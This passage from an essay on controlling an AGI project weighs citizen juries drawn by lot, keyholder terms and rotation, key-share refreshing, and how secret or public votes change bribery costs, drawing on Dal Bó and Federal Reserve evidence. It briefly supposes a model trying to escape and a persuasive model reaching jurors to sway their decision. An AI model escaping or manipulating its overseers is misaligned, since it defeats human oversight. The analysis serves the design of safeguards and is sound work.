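Suppose again that 35% of the public backs the leader, and that these supporters would always vote the leader's way while nobody else would. The chance that exactly two of three citizens are supporters is 3 × 0.35² × 0.65, or 23.9%, and the chance that all three are is 0.35³, or 4.3%. The chance of at least two supporters is therefore about 28%. For the jury, the chances of 17 through 25 supporters add up to 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,260.

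The jury is much harder to force, but with this threshold it is also easier to block. Since 17 of the 25 jurors must agree, nine refusals are enough to block a decision, and a leader with 35% support will usually have about nine supporters on the jury.

| Citizens drawn | Consents needed | Leader with 35% support can force a decision | Leader with 35% support can block one | Leader with 55% support can force a decision |
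|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 28% | 28% | 57% |
| 25 | 13 | 6% | 6% | 69% |
| 25 | 17 | 0.08% | 53% | 13% |
| 101 | 51 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 84% |

A jury of 101 that decides by simple majority protects well against a leader with minority support, but gives the key to a leader most of the public supports. Requiring 17 of 25 jurors to agree offers some protection against a popular leader too, but often leads to deadlock. For new key rules or a new military use, the higher threshold is probably better, because deadlock leaves things as they were.

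All these figures assume a fair draw, no bias in who volunteers or drops out, and no pressure on the citizens afterwards. They are very sensitive to the first two assumptions. If supporters make up 52% of the pool, as in the examples of uneven volunteering and crooked vetting, the chance of 17 loyal jurors rises from 0.08% to about 8%. A designer who has money for either a larger jury or an honest draw should spend it on making the draw honest.

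Citizens' keys are also useless if the other keyholders can meet the threshold without them. In a 6 of 9 scheme with three citizens, a leader who packs the other six seats doesn't need any citizen's consent. Raising the threshold to 7 of 9 helps only a little, because the leader then needs just one of the three citizens, and there is a 73% chance that at least one is a supporter. The same problem arises if a jury holds one key out of nine.

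The rules should therefore require the citizen jurors' consent separately, much as MacAskill's plan requires both a share of the votes and a number of founders. The project can enforce this technically by splitting the decryption key into two parts, both required, and using Shamir's method to divide one part among the appointed keyholders and the other among the jurors.

Individual citizens do have practical advantages. Three people can meet within a day and get to know the project's staff and work. They are also less likely to leak. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing a secret, the chance that at least one does is about 3% for three citizens and 22% for 25. Individual citizens therefore suit expansions that have to be decided in days. Power decisions should go to a jury, which is harder to coerce and usually has time to meet.

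### Citizens and outsiders who have held keys

Athens gave physical keys to a citizen chosen by lot. Fifty members of the Council at a time, the *prytaneis*, served as its standing committee, and each day they drew lots for a president, the *epistates*. Aristotle reports that the president served for one night and one day and could never serve again. During that time the president held the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that stored the city's treasures and records, and had to stay in the committee's building with a third of the committee. Anyone hoping to bribe the next keyholder would have had little time to do it.

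The resemblance to multi-key control is only partial. The president held the keys but could not veto how the city spent its money, and he was the only holder, whereas an AGI project would have several. Larger Athenian bodies drawn by lot had more power. The courts, for example, gave binding verdicts. Most had 500 jurors, and the most important cases had as many as 1,500.

The Athenians also worried about crooked draws. Aristotle writes that local districts used to sell some of the posts they filled by lot, so the city moved most of those draws to the larger tribes. In the courts, a second draw decided which courtroom each juror would sit in, so that nobody could gather favourable jurors for a particular case. The person who hung up the jurors' name tickets was also drawn by lot, because someone who held the job permanently might have tampered with the results.

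The closest modern case of outsiders guarding a key comes from the internet's address system. Computers check digital signatures to make sure a name, such as a bank's, leads to the right address, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. IANA, the body that manages the root, lets people from the wider technical community help look after the key. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes 14 officers who attend signing ceremonies and seven people who hold pieces needed to recover a backup. The officers bring the keys that open safe-deposit boxes containing the smart cards for the ceremony. They also watch the proceedings and, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, report back to the community.

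These representatives can't belong to any of the three organisations involved in managing the root. They pass a background check, and a pool of backups can replace them. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that each ceremony typically lasts three to four hours, and that the organisers call more than three officers in case of travel problems. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active representatives from 17 countries.

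IANA's arrangement, which began in 2010, shows that outsiders can take part in a demanding security procedure for years. But IANA chooses them itself, from volunteers who mostly know the field. If the director of an AGI project chose outsiders the same way, the director could fill the group with allies while meeting every published criterion. IANA also publishes the representatives' names and countries. Publishing these details builds trust in a routine ceremony, but it would endanger people who can refuse a would-be dictator.

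Citizens' assemblies draw people by lot but rarely give them power. Ireland's are the best known. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair met from 2012 to 2014 and recommended same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion, and voters repealed the constitutional ban in 2018. After a later assembly on gender equality, however, voters rejected two related amendments in 2024. In every case, parliament and the government decided what to put to voters, and the voters made the final decision.

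France's Citizens' Convention for Climate (2019–20) had 150 members, who met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. Vergne writes in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that more than 60% of them have now been implemented. Vergne, who argues for such assemblies, gives no source for the figure, which depends heavily on whether one counts proposals the government weakened.

The German-speaking region of East Belgium has made assemblies permanent. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, notes that the region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants but its own legislative powers. A council of 24 former participants chooses the topics, and a new panel drawn by lot deliberates on each one. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that the recommendations aren't binding, but parliament must debate them twice within a year of the panel's report. According to *Citizens'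 Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four panels, whole or modified, including seven of the 14 on care and 20 on housing.

This is a respectable record for advice, and it shows that ordinary people can produce proposals a parliament is willing to use. But it is weak evidence of how they would behave if a powerful leader badly needed their consent. Trial juries are better evidence, because their verdicts are binding and defendants sometimes threaten jurors.

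### Assemblies on AI

The assemblies on AI held in 2025 and 2026 have been advisory too. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the Swiss assembly, which met in November 2025, and a report that presents its proposals alongside a survey of 734 residents. The Snohomish County assembly considered how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that its members approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. That report puts the number of members at 40, while Mehr Demokratie puts it at 29. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes another assembly, whose members called for a law allowing companies to use Scottish health data only for public benefit. None of these groups had to make a decision about a frontier model.

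More ambitious proposals would let citizens deliberate on AI worldwide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and two colleagues suggested a global assembly in *Fortune* (2023). Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) set out a faster version in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. National assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for flouting.

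*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) addresses decisions closer to those of an AGI project. Landemore and Tang think that AI companies and governments would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same, and that this trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They propose a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as this witness. A keyholder would have more power than a witness, because it could withhold the consent a company needs to go ahead, as well as expose a company that breaks its promise. Landemore and Tang rely on assurance and explicitly reject coercion as the solution.

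Vergne suggests several juries to oversee AGI, including one for safety, one for rights and one to settle conflicts between the others, with a public record of every vote. Vergne doesn't say in the essay what happens if a company ignores a verdict. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in 2026, wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. This would also give citizens a voice in decisions that other people make.

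An older proposal comes closest to giving citizens a binding key. In a 2024 article published by Democracy Without Borders, Landemore recalls proposing with the philosopher John Tasioulas that a global citizens' assembly replace or join OpenAI's appointed board. That board was meant to control the company, so citizens on it could have had real power over its decisions. But the article doesn't specify a threshold or whether the citizens could block the other directors.

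### Whether citizens could do the job

Most people drawn by lot will know little about machine learning. Athens filled most civilian posts by lot but made exceptions for skill, electing its generals and letting them serve repeatedly. But a keyholder, unlike a general, doesn't run anything. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft by a writer named Kai on the blog Equality by Lot, compares jurors to film audiences, who can judge a film without being able to make one. Kai proposes that elected legislators write the options and large juries choose between them.

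This argument works for only some decisions in an AGI project. Citizens are as qualified as anyone to judge how much risk the public should accept, or whether police should use a model against protesters, but they would struggle to work out within an hour whether a model is trying to escape. They could still help with emergencies by approving the limits on emergency action beforehand and reviewing afterwards whether officials kept to them.

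The most serious objection is that citizens' judgement of acceptable risk depends on what others tell them about its size, so a director who controls the briefings can get the answer the director wants from an honest jury. A commenter on Kai's draft similarly asks who would watch the supposedly neutral moderators once a jury has the final say. Kai replies that juries could appoint the moderators and vote on removing them.

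East Belgium's panels choose which experts to hear and can demand extra sessions. That works well for housing, where independent experts are easy to find. In a secret AGI project, everyone who knows the facts may work for the director. Citizen keyholders would therefore need an adviser the director didn't appoint and the right to question any staff member in private. Harris and Harris want overseers to talk directly to researchers for much the same reason.

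AI makes the briefing problem worse. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (David Altman, 2026) describes how campaigners already use it to persuade voters. Many supporters of assemblies still want assemblies to use more AI. McKinney lists eleven possible uses, and Vergne imagines members using language models to translate evidence and find counterarguments. Landemore is more wary, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed.

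A jury has particular reason for caution because its assistant could be the model whose deployment it is considering. The project could ban that model from the jury room and rely on human briefers, with an older, separately audited model for translation. This is feasible for a few days of deliberation, but citizens who hold keys for months are much harder to protect, because a persuasive model could also reach them through their phones or through friends who have talked to it.

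Citizens can also be bribed or threatened, since they have families and mortgages and usually no bodyguards. Drawing them late makes this much harder. Suppose the project keeps 200 vetted citizens in its pool and draws 25 of them on the morning of a decision. If the jurors were known in advance, an attacker could bribe 17 of them. With the late draw, the attacker has to corrupt about 136 people, or 68% of the pool, to have roughly even odds of controlling 17 seats. Corrupting 70 leaves the chance below 0.1%, and every further approach adds to the risk that someone reports it. Three citizens who keep their keys for a year don't have this protection, because an attacker needs to find and frighten only two of them.

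Finally, voters don't elect citizen keyholders and can't remove them. Kai considers this a good reason not to give wide powers to a standing body drawn by lot, since its members could take bribes or rewrite the rules on their own selection and pay. A jury that disbands after answering one question has less opportunity to do either. Another commenter objects that such restrictions let experts decide in advance what ordinary people may do, which is the kind of elite rule that sortition is supposed to end. For an AGI project, Kai's caution seems wiser, because a standing group with a key to superintelligence would have far more to gain than a local assembly does.

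Jurors chosen by lot have no direct mandate, but neither do the appointed members of a technical board, and citizens who can only refuse need one less than a government does. Still, if a jury blocks a deployment that most voters want, the legislature has a better claim to speak for those voters than 25 randomly chosen citizens do. A jury's consent can therefore be a condition for a power decision, but it shouldn't replace the approval of elected representatives.

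### Captors who don't need to pack the jury

A leader who can't choose the citizens can still threaten or bribe them once they are drawn by lot, and a late draw makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Collusion becomes harder if a jury must consent, because the appointed keyholders can't vote themselves a benefit without persuading a group of strangers who change each time. They could try to win over the jury with a benefit for the whole country, such as a payment to every household, and jurors might sincerely approve. Sortition also doesn't stop a leader whom most people support, since a fair sample will contain the same majority.

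Kai points out that an authoritarian executive could bypass juries by preventing them from being selected. Under the default for power decisions, an absent jury counts as a refusal, and if the jurors hold half of the decryption key, the weights stay locked. But a model that is already running doesn't need unlocking, and a director can keep the model's new task from a jury by calling it routine. At least one citizen keyholder should therefore see the project's full list of decisions, including those the director has classed as minor, and be able to send any of them to a jury.

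## Setting terms and rotating keyholders

Unlike a jury drawn by lot, which disbands after one decision, appointed keyholders stay in office. A designer has to choose how long they serve, whether they can serve again, whether their terms end together or are staggered, and which jobs they may take afterwards. The designer can also rotate keyholders by choosing at random which of them rule on each decision. The published plans for an AGI project settle almost none of these choices, so the evidence comes from governments, a central bank, laboratory experiments and one AI company.

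### How fast a leader can fill the seats

Suppose decisions need 6 of 9 keyholders, a leader appoints a new keyholder whenever a term ends, and nobody leaves early. With staggered nine-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a leader in office for four years fills four seats, enough to block decisions but not to force them. With three-year terms, three seats open each year, so the leader fills six in two years and can then force any decision.

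If terms last *T* years, a seat opens every *T*/9 years. The leader needs 4*T*/9 years to appoint a blocking minority and 6*T*/9 years to appoint enough keyholders to meet the threshold.

| Length of term | A seat opens every | Seats filled in four years | Time until the leader can block | Time until the leader can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 months | All 9 | 1 year 4 months | 2 years |
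| 6 years | 8 months | 6 | 2 years 8 months | 4 years |
| 9 years | 1 year | 4 | 4 years | 6 years |
| 12 years | 1 year 4 months | 3 | 5 years 4 months | 8 years |
| 18 years | 2 years | 2 | 8 years | 12 years |

Short terms help a leader who appoints the keyholders to entrench power. Filling seats by lot removes this advantage because the leader has no say in who comes next, but frequent draws still give the leader more chances to get a sympathetic group. If 35% of the public supports the leader, nine citizens drawn at random have about a 5% chance of including at least six supporters. With nine new citizens every year, the chance of this happening at least once in four years is about 20%. For a jury of 25 with a threshold of 17, the four-year chance is only about 0.3%.

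The table optimistically assumes that the leader starts with no sympathisers among the keyholders. With two already in place, a leader reaches six seats in four years even under nine-year terms. A successor from the same party could also gain any seats still needed.

Staggering is still much better than having all nine of the nine-year terms end on the same day. If they did, a leader who serves four years would have a 4 in 9 chance of being in office that day and filling every seat. The leader fills four seats on average under either system, but never as many as six under staggered terms.

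The first appointments need their own rule. If one leader picks all nine of the first keyholders and gives them terms of one to nine years, with one term ending each year, six of them are still in office after three years. Instead, several appointers, such as the president, the opposition and the courts, could each fill some of the first nine seats.

The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, so one seat opens every two years. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent. A president who serves four years fills two seats, and it takes about eight years to fill a majority. Even then, the governors have only seven of the twelve votes on the committee that sets interest rates. The other five belong to the heads of regional reserve banks, whom the president doesn't appoint.

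In practice, many governors leave years before their terms end, which gives presidents extra seats to fill. An AGI project could avoid this by choosing substitutes in advance to serve out the terms of keyholders who leave early.

### Anthropic's self-selecting trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is probably the closest existing example of keyholder terms at an AI company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Shortly before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) put the trust's share at four of the seven seats. The trustees don't approve individual company decisions.

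According to Anthropic's 2023 statement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic has since said that they consult the company on these choices. The one-year term has not worked as a limit, since the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has now served for three years. He is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees and a vacancy in October 2026.

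Self-selection makes it hard for an outside leader to pack the group, because the leader has no seats to fill, but it leaves the group open to collusion. If trustees elect each other by simple majority, any three of the five could decline to re-elect the other two and replace them with allies within a year. The group could then keep re-electing itself indefinitely. One-year terms speed this up, just as they speed up packing by a leader who appoints the trustees.

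The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for letting self-appointed people override investors. They cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they think similar guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They are mainly concerned with the conflict between profit and mission, but a public keyholder body that chose its own members would be just as hard for outsiders to correct.

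Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the board will move to staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left. Its directors will be split into three groups of similar size, so anyone trying to replace a majority of a seven-member board through elections would need to win at least two rounds. Many companies once used this structure to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect every director annually.

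### Second terms and later jobs

Keyholders who want another term have a reason to please whoever can give it to them. When voters make that decision, this can improve keyholders' conduct. Brazilian mayors, for example, can't run for a third consecutive term. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) compared first-term and second-term mayors using audits of nearly 500 municipalities, which the federal government had picked by lottery. First-term mayors, who could run again, misappropriated 27% less money than second-term mayors.

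The difference was larger in places where people had less access to information. Auditors visited towns picked by lottery, but whether a mayor was in their last term was not random. Mayors who have already won twice may differ from other mayors in skill or experience, so Ferraz and Finan had to adjust for that statistically.

Unlike a mayor, an AGI keyholder whose second term depends on a president has a reason to vote the way the president wants, especially in the last year of the first term. A single long term removes that reason, but it also removes the good incentive that Ferraz and Finan found. Reappointment by the public or its representatives would keep more of that incentive, but they would need to know how the keyholder had voted. For keyholders appointed by a leader, a single term of nine or twelve years with regular audits of their finances is probably better.

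Limiting keyholders to a single term makes their next job matter more to them. Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's trustees, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected his decisions as a trustee. But trustees who hope for a job like that have a reason not to annoy the executives they are supposed to check.

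An AGI project could ban keyholders from working for the project, its contractors or the leader's office for five years after they leave. The ban should also cover consulting fees and shares. It would put off some of the best technical candidates, who may have few other places to work, so the project would have to pay former keyholders well during those years. Someone determined to win over a keyholder could still offer their spouse a job, or privately promise the keyholder a reward after the ban ends.

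### Leaders who outstay their terms

A term limit is only useful if people leave when their terms end. Several presidents have tried to get around their limits by means that looked legal.

Keyholders, or a leader who likes the current ones, could use the same methods.

| Method | A president who used it | What it could look like in an AGI project | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the limit | Yoweri Museveni, Uganda, 2005 | Keyholders vote to lengthen their own terms | Changes apply only to future keyholders |
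| Restarting the count under a new constitution | Abdoulaye Wade, Senegal, 2012 | The leader reorganises the project and all terms start again | Count a person's total years as a keyholder |
| Getting judges to reinterpret the limit | Evo Morales, Bolivia, 2017 | The project's lawyers decide that the limit doesn't apply | Only an outside court can interpret the rules |
| Installing a placeholder | Vladimir Putin, Russia, 2008 | A new keyholder takes instructions from the old one | Fill the seat by lot |
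| Delaying the election | Joseph Kabila, Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2016 | The leader names no successor, so the old keyholder stays | A substitute takes the seat automatically |

Delaying appointments is an especially easy tactic for a leader because it requires no action. If keyholders stay until they are replaced, the leader can keep friendly ones by not replacing them. If seats are instead left empty when terms end, four vacancies make a threshold of six impossible to reach. Automatically filling each seat with a substitute avoids both problems.

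People outside the project can object only if they know that a keyholder has stayed past their term, and in a secret project they may not know. So the project should publish when each seat's term ends, even if it has to keep some of the keyholders' names secret.

The technical lock also has to enforce the end of a term, because a departing keyholder may have copied their share of the decryption key. The remaining keyholders can make that copy useless by refreshing the shares. In the earlier example, the key was 5 and the shares were points on the line *y* = 5 + 3*x*. The keyholders jointly pick a line that passes through zero, such as *y* = 2*x*, and add it to the old one to get *y* = 5 + 5*x*. The new shares are (1, 10), (2, 15) and (3, 20), and any two of them still reveal the 5. Someone who combines the old share (1, 8) with the new share (2, 15) gets a line that crosses the *y*-axis at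 1, which is the wrong key.

Old shares still work with each other, though, so under a 6-of-9 lock, six people who kept their old shares could unlock the weights years later. To prevent this, the project has to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy every copy that the old key can open.

### If the decisive period lasts months

Ordinary terms rotate keyholders too slowly for a sudden transition to AGI. With nine seats and nine-year terms, only one or two seats open if the decisive period lasts 18 months, and at most one opens if it lasts six. The keyholders in office at the start then make nearly all the important decisions, and a leader who spent the previous four years filling seats already has a blocking minority.

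Shortening the terms to fit the period would make things worse. With two-month staggered terms, a leader who appoints keyholders would fill six of the nine seats in about six weeks. Long terms stop a leader from packing the keyholders during the crisis, but they also keep in place any keyholders the leader has already captured.

Rotation by case still works, because each new decision brings a new draw, however quickly the decisions come. Many courts assign judges to cases at random for a similar reason. Suppose the project draws nine keyholders from a pool of 27 for each decision, and six of the nine must agree. If the same nine people always held the keys, a captor who bribed six of them could force every decision. With the pool, six bribes work only if the draw picks all six people, which happens about once in 3,500 draws. The captor would have to bribe 17 of the 27 to have a better than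 even chance of forcing a given decision.

Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) tested a version of this idea in a laboratory in Bonn, after the German government had decided to rotate officials in posts prone to corruption. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004. Students played either a firm or an official for 30 rounds. In each round, the firm could offer a bribe of up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, and an official who accepted received three times that amount. The official then made either an honest decision or one that gave the firm 20 more talers but cost the official six and each of the 16 other players three. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

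In an earlier experiment, 36 students played in fixed pairs. Abbink instead had 54 students play with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The average bribe fell from 2.93 to 1.65 talers, and the share of manipulated decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms offered less, and officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour. Officials know that a firm can't reward them later if it meets a different official next time.

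Later experiments broadly agree that rotation reduces corruption among officials, but their results on bribe offers are less consistent. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* describes experiments in both countries in which officials returned favours to strangers less often. German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes.

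All these experiments involve small sums and repeated petty favours, whereas a would-be dictator may need to buy only one decision. Abbink notes that bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and the committee members may never deal with each other again. Keyholders might take a much greater risk for a share in control of a superintelligence than students did for a few marks. The random draw would still make it harder to know whom to bribe, a separate advantage from breaking up long relationships.

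Rotating keyholders by case can protect against packing less well than a fixed group does. Suppose the 27 keyholders have nine-year staggered terms, so that three seats open each year and a leader fills 12 in four years. In a fixed group of nine, the leader would fill four seats over the same period, too few to force a decision alone. If nine keyholders are instead drawn from the pool for each case, the draw includes at least six of the 12 loyalists about 11% of the time. A leader who could bring ten separate requests would have about a 68% chance of getting at least one approved by six or more loyalists.

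The project should therefore draw new keyholders only for a truly new question, and a refusal should stand until the full pool votes to reopen it. Power decisions should require the consent of two thirds of the whole pool, or 18 people in a pool of 27, since these decisions can usually wait and a draw that happened to favor approval could do permanent damage. Rotation by case suits expansions better, because they come up often and may have to be decided within days.

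Drawing keyholders by lot for each decision is also hard to enforce with the lock alone. If all 27 keyholders hold shares and any six shares unlock the weights, six captured keyholders can use the weights even if their names weren't drawn. The project would need a tamper-resistant device that releases the key only to the people drawn for that decision. The keyholders would then have to audit the device and whoever maintains it.

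### Lost expertise and stronger staff

The project loses experience when it replaces keyholders. Under staggered nine-year terms, one keyholder in nine is in the first year of the job at any time. Under staggered three-year terms, one in three is, and under one-year terms without renewal, all of them are. If it takes a year to learn to judge a safety case, keyholders with one-year terms will depend entirely on what other people tell them.

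Critics of term limits for US state legislators have long argued that when experienced legislators have to leave, influence passes to governors, the permanent bureaucracy and lobbyists, who know more than the newcomers. But term limits also have a drawback for lobbyists, who, like the firms in Abbink's experiment, keep having to deal with strangers.

In an AGI project, the director corresponds to the governor, and the engineers and security officials to the bureaucracy. They know the systems, write the briefings and remain after each keyholder leaves. AI advisers could increase their influence, because a new keyholder will be tempted to ask the project's own model to explain what the previous keyholder knew. Keyholders should therefore have their own small staff, whom the director can't hire or promote. Each new keyholder should also spend a few months observing before receiving a key.

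The Federal Reserve rotates votes among the heads of its 12 regional banks without losing their experience. All 12 attend the meetings on interest rates and join the discussion, but only five vote at a time. The head of the New York bank always votes, and the others take turns in an order fixed in advance, so anyone wanting to influence a future vote knows years ahead who will cast it. An AGI project could instead draw the voters at random and still let the rest of the pool attend.

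That would keep all 27 keyholders familiar with the project, but it would also triple the number of keyholders who could leak its secrets. For the most sensitive decisions, the project could brief the whole pool on the general situation and show the technical details only to the nine it has drawn.

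## Publishing how keyholders voted

People outside the project can judge a keyholder only if they know how that keyholder voted. A project could publish only the decision, or it could add the tally, each keyholder's vote, the reasons and the dissenters' arguments. It could release this information immediately, after some months or after decades, either to everyone or only to legislators and judges with security clearance. These choices are largely separate, so judges could see each keyholder's vote the same day, for example, while the public waits five years.

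Whether to publish keyholders' names with their votes is the hardest choice. If the public knows who consented to a bad decision, it can punish a keyholder who sold a vote. But the buyer can also check that the keyholder voted as agreed, and a leader who has threatened the keyholders can see who disobeyed. General elections use secret ballots partly to prevent this kind of vote buying and intimidation, while most legislatures record their members' votes by name.

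### Buying a majority for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how cheaply a briber can buy a committee whose votes are visible. Its argument uses three voters, but it also works for five keyholders who decide by simple majority.

Suppose a director wants approval for a deployment that would harm each keyholder by the equivalent of $100,000. All five intend to refuse. The director privately promises each of them $1 for consenting, plus $100,000 if that consent proves decisive, meaning that the decision would have failed without it. This happens only if exactly three keyholders consent. Each keyholder then faces these outcomes:

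| How many of the other four consent | Result of refusing | Result of consenting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the deployment fails either way) | $0 | +$1 |
| 2 (this keyholder decides) | $0 | −$100,000 + $100,000 + $1 = +$1 |
| 3 or 4 (the deployment passes either way) | −$100,000 | −$99,999 |

In every row, consenting leaves a keyholder a dollar better off than refusing, so all five consent. No single vote is decisive, because the deployment would still pass if any one of them refused. The director pays $5 in total, and each keyholder ends up $99,999 worse off than if all had refused. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each would still gain a dollar by breaking a promise to refuse. They would need an enforceable agreement, such as one requiring deposits that anyone who consents must forfeit.

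The method works with any threshold short of unanimity. In a 6 of 9 scheme, a briber who approaches exactly six keyholders has to pay each of them in full, because each consent is decisive. If the briber approaches seven, no single consent is decisive, and all seven cost almost nothing. The bribes therefore total $7 if two of the nine keyholders can't be bribed, but $600,000 if three can't, because only six are then left to approach.

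Real keyholders may have a conscience, or may doubt that the director would pay. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps promises, as a company that lobbies for decades might to protect its reputation. A would-be dictator who is about to control a superintelligence has less reason to keep them. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* considers members who coordinate on the outcome they like best. The briber then has to pay real money, but bribing more members than necessary still lowers the bribe each one requires, because each is less likely to cast the deciding vote.

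### What secrecy and unanimity change

If votes are secret, the director can't tell whose consent was decisive. The director can still promise to pay chosen keyholders if the deployment passes, but Dal Bó shows that the director must then compensate a majority in full. Compensating three of the five keyholders costs just over $300,000.

A unanimity rule makes every consent decisive, which raises the price of buying approval to $500,000, but it also makes blocking almost free. To block a decision, a briber can offer two keyholders the same kind of deal for refusing. If both refuse, neither refusal is decisive, and the briber owes $2.

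Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity by secret vote after hearing the briber's offers. If all five must agree to switch, the briber can prevent it by paying one of them $100,000. If any one of them can order the switch, the briber must pay the full $500,000, but each member can then veto anything. A milder version would let one keyholder's objection move a decision to a stricter class. It works best if the objector can stay anonymous.

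Even with a secret ballot, a tally of 5 to 0 reveals how everyone voted. The director can exploit this by promising each keyholder a small sum only if the vote is unanimous. A keyholder who expects the other four to consent would then lose the money by refusing, without changing the decision. This offer is weaker than the first one because it doesn't influence someone who expects the others to refuse. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot*, a model of bribery in elections, finds that a broker can keep bribed voters in line as long as officials publish results for small groups. Nine keyholders are a very small group, so a project that wants secrecy should announce only whether a decision met the threshold.

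Secret votes also do little against threats. Dal Bó's briber can only offer money, but a leader can threaten to ruin all five keyholders if the decision fails. The leader doesn't need to know who refused, and never has to carry out the threat if the keyholders give in.

The worst case is that only the captor can see the votes, which might happen if the director's staff run the voting system. Dal Bó points out that publishing the votes is better if the briber has a spy, because the public then knows as much as the briber.

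### When public votes cost more to buy

Publishing names can also raise the price of a bribe, because the briber has to make up for whatever exposure costs the keyholder. Suppose a keyholder whom the public sees consenting to the bad deployment loses a post of some value. If votes are secret, the public can't tell who consented, and Dal Bó assumes that it replaces everyone. Applying the same method to five keyholders gives these prices:

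| Value of the lost post | Cheapest bribe with named votes | Cheapest bribe with secret votes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 | $300,000 |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| $300,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $400,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

With named votes, the briber usually does best by bribing four keyholders, so that no single vote is decisive, and paying each for the lost post. With secret votes, the briber pays three keyholders for both the lost post and the harm they suffer from the bad decision. Named votes are therefore cheaper to buy unless exposure hurts a keyholder at least three times as much as the bad decision does. Their one lasting advantage is that the public can remove the guilty keyholders and keep the honest ones.

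Keyholders serving a single long term may have little to lose from exposure, since they can't be reappointed. Naming them is a deterrent only if they also risk removal or prosecution.

The public must also be able to recognise a bad vote. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless the pressure on individual voters is both strong and well informed. Most people can't judge a safety case because they aren't allowed to read it. A leader can also bribe the people a keyholder represents. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, the US could promise each founding country early access to the AGI if its vote proves decisive. Voters in those countries might then reward their governments for consenting.

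Citizen jurors should vote in secret because, like voters in a general election, they represent only themselves and can't lose an office. Appointed keyholders answer to someone, and at least that person or body should know how they voted.

### What happened at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence on how publicity changes a committee comes from the group that sets US interest rates. This evidence shows the effect of publishing the committee's debates, since its members' votes were already public.

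Federal Reserve staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones too, each after five years.

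*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to disagree with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, once they knew that outsiders would read their words. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compares the committee's 32 meetings in 1989–92 with its 32 in 1994–97. Voting members voiced disagreement 48 times in the first period and 27 times in the second. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13, including a fall from 16 to 2 among the governors based in Washington.

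The committee changed interest rates ten times in the second period and only five times in the first, so a calmer economy doesn't obviously explain the drop. But other things also changed, including some of the members.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) deals with this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Outsiders know less about newcomers, so newcomers should care more about what the transcripts reveal. The study covers meetings from 1989 to 1997 and the 19 people who were on the committee in late 1993, and it uses software to sort their words into 40 topics. It analyzes the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, separately from the discussion of policy, in which they react to the chairman's proposal.

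| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Change for newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned, economy discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers mentioned, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
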